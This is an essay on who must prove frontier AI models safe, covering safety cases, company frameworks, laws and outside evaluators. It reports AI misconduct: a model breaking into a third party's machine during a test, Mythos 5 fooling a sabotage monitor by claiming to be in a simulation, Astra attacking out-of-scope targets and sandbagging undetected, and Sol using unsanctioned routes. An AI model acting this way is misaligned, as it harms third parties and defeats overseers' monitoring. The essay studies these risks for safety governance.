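Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to keep the internet off by default and to verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable and have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims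 about the environment, because a claim that turns out to be false gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

Clear instructions aren't enough, though. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic therefore also wants a monitor that checks the model's actions against the scope of the exercise, and that alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes beyond it. OpenAI said it would review its arrangements with outside testers, including when a test has to stop.

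A model should also be able to stop a test on its own. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime broke into a third party's machine.

These precautions can make a capability test less informative. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could fetch tools and work as a real attacker would. In a sealed range, an agent may fail because it lacks a tool that anyone could download. Evaluators can install the likely tools beforehand, but they won't think of everything. If a monitor ends a run early, evaluators also can't tell whether the model would have completed the task, so they should record the run as stopped. Counting it as a failure would make a dangerous model look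 less capable.

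## What a developer has to show once a model could cause harm

Before April 2026, a developer could answer worries about a model attacking a whole company network by pointing out that no model had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of such an attack. This answer applied whether the worry was about criminals using the model, thieves stealing it, or the model itself misbehaving. Then Claude Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack, so its developer could no longer give this answer for that model.

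Such a model would lead to real break-ins only if someone could get it to attack a network or it attacked one by itself. The Last Ones doesn't measure how likely either is. A developer that releases the model is in effect claiming that both risks are low enough. The developer is also best placed to check, because it has the weights, training records and logs of user requests, and it can change the model. Many people conclude that the developer should have to supply the evidence.

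That last step is the disputed one, since being well placed to provide evidence doesn't by itself create a duty to provide it. The argument also needs the fairness premise that most of the people a cyberattack would hurt never agreed to the risk and have no way to investigate it. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency for communications policy, takes the broader view that anyone who releases an AI system should be responsible for proving that it performs as claimed.

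### Two proposals from 2023

Barnes proposed a rule of this kind for models significantly more capable than GPT-4. A company could scale one up if evaluators had tested it carefully and found it below the self-copying threshold. Otherwise, the company would need some other "safety argument", which it could disclose, that the larger model wouldn't be dangerous. Even then, she thought the company should probably scale up in fairly small steps, with a check at each one, rather than multiply training compute by a hundred at once. She wanted checks before training as well as before release, because using a model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone.

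In the April 2023 essay *Reframing the burden of proof* (first circulated as *Shifting the burden of proof*), Akash objected to a norm among some people who worked on evaluations. They thought a company should be free to release a model as long as ARC Evals couldn't find anything wrong with it. Akash wanted developers to show that their models were safe. The essay argued that the possible harm was much larger than the benefit of getting the model a few years sooner, that tests might never become good enough to detect every danger, and that developers had more money, expertise and access than outside evaluators.

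The essay modeled its approach on drug approval. A pharmaceutical company has to run the trials, report the risks and wait for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a drug. The comparison works well for deciding who should do the work, but is less helpful for deciding what evidence would be enough. A drug company tests a fixed product for a stated condition, while a language model has no fixed use and a new scaffold can change what it does.

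Some readers also objected to the FDA as a model. In the replies to *Reframing the burden of proof*, one commenter pointed out that the agency had kept safe and effective medicines off the market, and suggested aviation instead. Another answered that the FDA was the more relevant comparison, because too much caution in aviation mostly costs money, while a regulator of drugs or AI can do serious harm by being too strict as well as too lax.

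### Three questions inside "burden of proof"

The phrase "burden of proof" covers who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be and what happens if it is missing. These can vary separately:

| | Who must produce evidence | How strong | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm Akash criticised | Outside evaluators | Enough to show danger | The company can release the model |
| Barnes's proposal | Evaluators first, then the developer if the model isn't below the threshold | A high bar once catastrophe is possible | The developer doesn't scale up |
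| Akash's proposal | The developer | Beyond reasonable doubt | The model doesn't get approval |

Requiring developers to test their models doesn't settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft bill that would require developers to test their models and publish the findings, and would let the government block a release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of serious harm. If the evidence, much of it produced by developers, was too inconclusive for the government to decide, the model could apparently still be released.

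How much safety a developer has to show can vary enormously. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of keeping the probability of a catastrophe below 0.1% for as long as an approval lasts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is already unacceptable. If the approval lasts a year, the second limit is 10,000 times stricter. Both numbers are illustrations, but two people who agree that developers should prove safety could disagree by that much about the acceptable risk.

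If a developer lacks the required evidence, it could have to halt further work on capabilities until the necessary precautions are in place, as described in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk about company commitments. A milder consequence would be releasing the model to fewer people. Without any consequence, the duty to provide evidence would be optional in practice. *Have we already lost*, a 2026 post by a co-author of an early proposal for such commitments, says that the original vision of companies halting when they find dangerous capabilities "seems unlikely to work".

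### When "we cannot rule it out" counts as a positive result

A test can show that a model is below a capability threshold, show that it is above the threshold, or be inconclusive. If a developer may go ahead only after showing that the model is below the threshold, an inconclusive result prevents that just as a result above the threshold would.

There is a simple cost argument for treating it this way. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, H the expected harm that precautions would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the precautions. They are worth taking when pH is greater than C, or when

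p > C / H

If precautions cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm from a model capable of causing it, they are worth taking whenever the probability that the model is capable exceeds 1%. Even a negative test result may not bring the probability below 1%, since an imperfect test can easily leave it at several per cent.

Companies have acted on this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic tightened its precautions for Claude Opus 4 because the model *might* have dangerous biological abilities. In December 2025, OpenAI was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity as one of two developments behind its concern about growing risks.

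Besides imposing the burden of precautions, the rule can discourage further testing. If the tests are too imprecise to clear any model, every new model gets the same result, and the developer has little reason to keep running them once it has adopted the precautions. Nobody then learns how far the model is past the threshold, which matters for deciding whether the precautions are enough.

### The answers that remain

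A developer that can't claim its model is unable to cause harm can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start writing the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system.

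Buhl and colleagues say the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless there is a convincing argument otherwise. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the test results imply an acceptable risk, so a list of completed tests isn't enough. The developer also has to say where the argument applies, including who will have access and how much improvement in scaffolds the argument allows for. Typically, the developer writes the case, somebody independent reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Critics of safety cases in other industries say the cases can give false assurance, and there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

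Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The model could cause one if it were unrestricted, but not with the safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber doesn't steal. The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
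- **Deference:** the head of the security service vouches for the diamond. A credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe.

This scheme places refusals under trustworthiness, although developers often list refusal training among their safeguards. The distinction affects what a developer has to show, because a filter can block a harmful answer whatever the model is disposed to do, while a refusal is only as reliable as the model's own behaviour.

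Control and trustworthiness also depend on keeping the weights secure, since a thief could run the model without its filters and train away its refusals. Control and trustworthiness offer almost no protection against misuse of an open-weight model. Once such a model can do the harmful thing, the developer has to base its argument on conditions in the rest of the world, for example that criminals already have equally capable models or that likely targets have fixed their weaknesses.

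### One completed network attack

Suppose a developer's new model completes The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as Mythos Preview did. The developer might first try a narrower inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how to break a claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities into smaller claims, each linked to a risk, a proxy task and a test result. The developer could no longer claim that the model can't break into a small, weakly defended network, but it could still argue that the model can't get past a capable security team.

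To support that claim, the developer would need to test the model against live defenders, with good scaffolds, large token budgets and enough attempts to detect a modest success rate. The results would also need a margin of safety, such as the model failing even against a weaker team. They would reassure a bank, but not a dentist's office with no security team. That reassurance might not last long, as both Astra models solved AISI's harder range within eight months of the first success on The Last Ones.

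#### Safeguards against a criminal customer

If the concern is an attack by a criminal with an ordinary account, the developer can argue that its safeguards would stop it. Clymer and colleagues say the developer should assume that some users, and perhaps the model too, are pursuing their best strategy for causing harm. A red team, a group of people who play the attackers, then tries to find those strategies and make them work. The developer has to show that the red team is about as good at this as real criminals, who may be more numerous and have more time.

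A filter's block rate isn't enough to estimate how many attacks will succeed, because that also depends on the rest of the system. Imagine that 1,000 criminals try to use the model, a filter blocks 99% of their attempts, and the model succeeds in 30% of the attempts that get through. If each criminal tries once, about three attacks succeed. If each tries fifty times, about 150 succeed. Permanently closing an account after its first blocked attempt would bring the number back to about three, but only if people couldn't open new accounts. The developer therefore needs evidence about repeat attempts and new accounts as well as the filter's accuracy. It also needs to know whether the filter recognises an attack that somebody has split into innocent-looking requests.

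#### Safeguards against the model itself

The same model might attack a network without being asked, perhaps while doing engineering work inside the company. The safeguards against this are isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company believes frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape the sandbox. Failed attempts are useful evidence that the isolation works, provided the models were really trying.

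Several layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one job in 1,000, and each of two monitors misses 1% of such attempts. A harmful action gets past both monitors in one job in ten million if their misses are unrelated, but in one job in 100,000 if they miss the same attempts.

Real monitors can miss far more, as Anthropic's sabotage monitor did when it treated Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation as true. Clymer and colleagues list other reasons several models might fail together, such as similar training data, a prompt that disables all of them, or models deliberately waiting for the same opportunity. A developer that relies on layers has to address each of these.

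#### Trusting the model

The developer could instead argue that the model wouldn't attack anyone even if it had the chance. This requires evidence that the model behaves well in a wide range of situations, and a reason to expect the same in situations nobody tested. Test runs without an attack aren't enough on their own, because it would take about three million of them to show with 95% confidence that the model launches an unprompted attack in fewer than one job in a million.

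The available evidence falls well short of what a developer would have to show. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced misaligned outcomes 18.8% of the time on an internal OpenAI test of computer use, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still high if the outcome is an attack on somebody's network. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in tests of its ability to evade oversight, and Astra did worse than Sol on unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations.

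Clymer and colleagues suggest narrowing the problem in steps. The developer would use layers of monitoring to handle isolated lapses, rule out the other causes of joint failure, and then show that the model isn't pretending to be safe while it waits for an opportunity. They expected that strong arguments of this kind for advanced models would require fundamental research advances. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and so relied heavily on security and sandboxing during research.

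Safeguards may be only a temporary answer, though. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that manipulate people. It predicts that control arguments will also fail once models are about as capable as human experts, because a human red team can no longer claim to have tried everything the model might. The developer would then have to rely on trustworthiness arguments. Even a deference argument would require the developer to show first that the AI adviser was trustworthy.

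A developer would need a separate argument for each route to the harm, because a strong argument about one route doesn't make up for a missing argument about another. It could rely on filters and account checks to stop criminals from misusing the model, security to stop thieves from stealing it, and monitoring, with some evidence of good behaviour, to address harm by the model itself.

### Objections and replies

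A developer can defend a limited claim about safety, such as that a model with stated safeguards and vetted customers will very rarely contribute to a successful attack. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* explains that engineers similarly test a metal bar against limits set in advance for load and temperature, rather than proving it will never break, and that the same bar can pass for one use and fail for another. A common complaint about requiring proof of safety is that nobody can prove a negative. In the replies to *Reframing the burden of proof*, one commenter argued that because nobody knew what such a proof would look like, requiring one amounted to banning AI development. Another suggested "burden of evidence" as a better phrase.

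This only partly answers the commenter. The same post includes the complaint that machine learning has no agreed limits to test against. If the required evidence is strong enough, no developer will be able to supply it for some models, and the rule will stop those models. Supporters of the rule should accept this openly, since stopping a model that nobody can show to be safe is part of the rule's purpose. Strict rules might also hold back careful developers while less careful ones go ahead, but that is mainly a reason to apply the same rule to everyone.

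People also rightly object that success in a test isn't harm in the world. The Last Ones, for example, has no defenders. But a positive result changes what the developer must do even if it doesn't show that the model will cause harm, because the developer has lost its evidence that the model can't. If the remaining obstacles in the real world are what keep people safe, the developer can say so and test them. It can't reasonably cite failures as evidence of safety and then dismiss a success on the same test as unrealistic.

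A harder objection is that if the developer owes an explanation only after a positive result, evaluators still have the burden of finding the danger, and the developer has no duty to explain a danger they miss. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that regulators should want more than a "mere absence of clear evidence of danger". Treating inconclusive results as positive helps, because evaluators then don't have to prove that the model is dangerous. Barnes also hoped to shift more of the work to companies, which would argue that their models were below the threshold and would stay below it as tools improved. Evaluators would later check those predictions, and a company that had underestimated progress might have to be evaluated more often.

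Someone still needs access to check the developer's claims. The Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack struggled to get the full dataset and couldn't query the model involved. The claims also have to be specific enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish their evidence than audit structured safety cases.

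As another remedy, Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to argue the opposite side in a "risk case," written alongside the developer's safety case. The idea goes back to the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong.

Finally, if a low score spares a company from making a safety case, the company has a reason to test badly, for example by using a poor scaffold or a small token budget. Barnes hoped to give an outside auditor the model and a fixed budget for improving its performance, but acknowledged that this becomes difficult when elicitation methods improve quickly. It would also help to require companies to show that their tests work, for example by using the same methods to recover abilities that researchers have hidden in other models.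 A low score on a weak test would then not establish that the model lacks an ability, so the company would still have to make a safety case.

Review only works if the reviewer is willing to reject a weak test, and a reviewer the company chose may not be. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. This seems more promising for ordinary hacking losses, which insurers can price, than for a catastrophe larger than any insurer could pay for.

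### The forecast that inability arguments would fail

How soon this matters depends on how long developers can argue that their models are unable to cause harm. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted a prediction by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". One sign was a model's score on Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79%.

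"Fail" could mean that developers could no longer show that their models lacked dangerous abilities, or that the models demonstrably had them. In biology, the forecast did well in the first sense. Within months, Anthropic stopped relying on inability for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices. The forecast did poorly in the second sense, because the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no significant benefit for novices. And in August 2025, OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly with a new inability argument.

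In cybersecurity, OpenAI began assuming that new models could pose a high risk just before the year was up, and a model first completed The Last Ones about three months later. For autonomous replication and AI research, the forecast was too early. In late 2025, METR was still making what were essentially inability arguments for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and in June 2026 it was still doing so for GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to automate AI research. Shlegeris was about right for the two kinds of misuse that companies test most, if failing means that companies could no longer rule the ability out.

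Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready for the arguments developers would need once they could no longer show that a model was unable to cause harm. That remained true for more than a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

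## How company policies and laws assign the burden

Much of this burden comes from companies' own promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. All three frameworks require the company to justify releasing such a model. But the company also chooses the tests, judges its own justification and can rewrite the policy. Laws in Europe and the United States have reduced this freedom, mostly by requiring companies to publish their policies and report serious incidents.

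### OpenAI's thresholds and tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while one at "Critical" could create a new kind of danger. The table shortens the definitions.

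| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
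| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have sufficient safeguards before release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |

Under OpenAI's rules for elicitation, evaluators should try to bring out everything that the attacker in the threat model could get from the AI model. They should use its most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, and they should fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. If a model might be sandbagging, evaluators should find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound. The second option is hard to follow because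 nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a bound.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides beforehand what scores would suggest, but not prove, that a model has reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores against the other evidence and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or expert testing. Under the framework, staff should start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. They aren't required to treat an inconclusive result as a crossing, so how cautious the policy is depends a good deal on the people applying it.

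Those people work for the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. In August 2026, there was a dispute about whether OpenAI still had a dedicated team to do the assessments. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, while OpenAI said that the team still existed.

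### What OpenAI has to show after a positive result

Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a report listing the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, how well they work and how much risk remains. The company can claim that malicious users can't get dangerous help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address harm from the model itself, the company can claim that the model can't act autonomously, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it can't reach anything important.

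The company therefore uses propensity evidence at this second stage, as part of its answer. The 2025 version also no longer includes rerunning the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, a practice OpenAI now calls flawed. A model that refuses the test questions would score low on such a rerun, even if a determined user could get past the refusals.

The framework's weakest part is its standard of proof. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't give a probability for what counts as sufficient. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general directions for misuse safeguards but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the company had met its standard.

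### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was stricter about inconclusive results. Under the version that applied in May 2025, the company could keep its existing precautions only if it determined that a new model was sufficiently far below the relevant threshold. Evaluators had to test a version of the model whose safety training wouldn't interfere, using about as much elicitation as a realistic attacker could manage. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the decision. If they couldn't rule out the dangerous ability, the model needed the next set of precautions, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

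The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Evaluators give models scaffolds so that the tests also cover systems that people are likely to build with the models, and they set an alert below each level, much like the yellow line that Barnett and Thiergart describe. Before the public release of a model that has reached a level, the developers have to write a safety case. On paper, this is the most direct statement of the burden in the three frameworks, although one of the company's own governance bodies reviews the safety case.

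### Precautionary decisions in 2025 and early 2026

Claude Opus 4 was the first real test of Anthropic's rule. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold, so it applied ASL-3, which strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights and added filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High capability in biology even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

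These decisions are good evidence that the companies would act on a result of "we can't rule it out", at least when the precautions still allow a release. Filters and extra security cost money and annoy some customers, but the company can still sell the product. The Critical level is a harder test of a company's resolve because its precautions start during development.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring every use of it as an agent, and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements.

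On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. If an alert suggested that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue, at least for these alerts.

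It's hard to say how much of this was due to the framework alone. The attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI weeks earlier, and the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause to that incident. Without the attack, a capability result might have led to a much shorter pause.

*Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, said Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

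The Critical definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. OpenAI presumably reasoned that a model that could succeed against these two could succeed against others. This inference was reasonable and cautious, since a company trying to avoid the Critical classification could have kept asking for more examples.

#### The case for releasing it

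The same post argued that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. However, an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. This isn't an estimate of how many real attacks would succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and filters and account checks can also block them. But it shows why the argument for release depends on those other safeguards.

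To test whether the models would cause harm themselves, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. With the production safeguards off, Sol tried to use those routes in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Even a hundred tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Astra also attacked out-of-scope projects in AISI's simulations, so its good behaviour didn't carry over to a somewhat different situation.

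OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, included evidence on both sides. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But when testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without getting caught. Because it was following instructions, this is evidence that it can hide its abilities, but little evidence of whether it would choose to. The result still weakens two parts of the argument, because OpenAI relies on monitoring as a safeguard and will have to rely on capability tests to classify later models in the same line.

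OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned a programme for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted, and OpenAI acknowledged, that the limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing their own weaknesses.

#### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the update wasn't ready when Astra arrived. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, and smaller-scale training had continued in the meantime.

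OpenAI could reply that Astra wasn't officially Critical until September, and that by then it had set new requirements and described them publicly. That may satisfy the rule's wording, which lets the company end a halt by writing down a standard. But outsiders had no pre-decision standard to compare the safeguards with. A developer that sets the standard while its own model is being assessed has a lighter burden than the word "halt" suggests.

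OpenAI has since moved some of the burden to earlier stages. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. The software running the model requests permission from a central service before producing output. Staff can stop a task within 35 seconds, and if the service fails, the models it controls also stop.

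### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for Anthropic's safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and on Anthropic's reports assessing the risks from its models.

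Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company stops by itself, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, particularly if the leading company also does much of the safety research. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to go ahead. If the pledge lapses then, the public has to rely on the company's judgement, which the pledge was supposed to replace.

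OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions somewhat restrain a race to the bottom, although if the other developer had no safeguards, OpenAI could stay more protective with only minimal ones.

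Both companies slowed down later in the year. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after one of them got limited internet access through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. So the weaker pledge did not end pauses, but each company chose when to stop and what it required before resuming. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

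### What the laws require

The European Union comes closest to making developers prove that their models are safe. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, goes ahead only if the model meets them, and explains its reasoning in a report to the European Commission's AI Office.

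The code is also unusual in setting requirements for elicitation. Evaluators must use up-to-date methods that reduce the chance of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, and must match what realistic attackers could do. An evaluator who got a low score using a poor scaffold would therefore be violating the code as well as producing weak evidence.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the act. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require stronger safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it can release a model without prior approval and keep it on the market unless the Commission intervenes.

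California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. They can be fined for breaking these rules or making false statements. The law doesn't require a developer to show that a model is safe enough, so a company with a modest plan can comply by carrying it out.

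So it matters which promises a company puts in its legal document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Regulators would probably find those extra practices harder to enforce, because the company presents them as voluntary.

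New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor then negotiated amendments that modelled the act on California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which can reveal whether a company follows its safety plan, though a company with a weak plan could still pass.

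SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have received some protection in court if their models caused harm. Certification would have been voluntary, so the bill would have rewarded evidence of safety but not required it. It could also have recreated the problem of certifiers depending on the companies they judge.

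The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the accord includes an agreement to independent assessments of the company's safety controls. An assessor can publish an unfavourable finding, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a model.

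Courts may settle some of this. ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In a lawsuit of this kind, the state has to make the case after the harm has happened, whereas supporters of a shifted burden want the company to make the case beforehand.

### Who gets to check

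A published plan or risk report is useful only if someone outside the company can find its mistakes. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to outside capability tests only where it thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available. Business Standard noted in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

#### The dispute over Britain's institute

UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. According to reports in September 2026, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

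In October, The Indian Express reported that AI minister Kanishka Narayan had confirmed the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it was testing new OpenAI models by then, but they don't show what happened with Mythos 5.1.

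The episode is more worrying than a short delay would suggest, because AISI has produced some of the most detailed public evidence about these models. If a developer or a foreign government can block its access to a model, the public may lose the only independent result available before release. Narayan himself said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

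The US government has its own evaluator, the recently renamed Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the center. Scale has kept the questions private, so developers can't train on them. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were about 50% accurate on average and 67% at best. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The government still has to decide what score should have consequences.

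#### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, these evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers. Outside testers usually get considerably less access.

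Apollo's work is especially relevant now that arguments that models are unable to cause harm are failing. A team of six will spend four months checking four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims concern propensity and monitoring, and outsiders could hardly check them by questioning a finished model.

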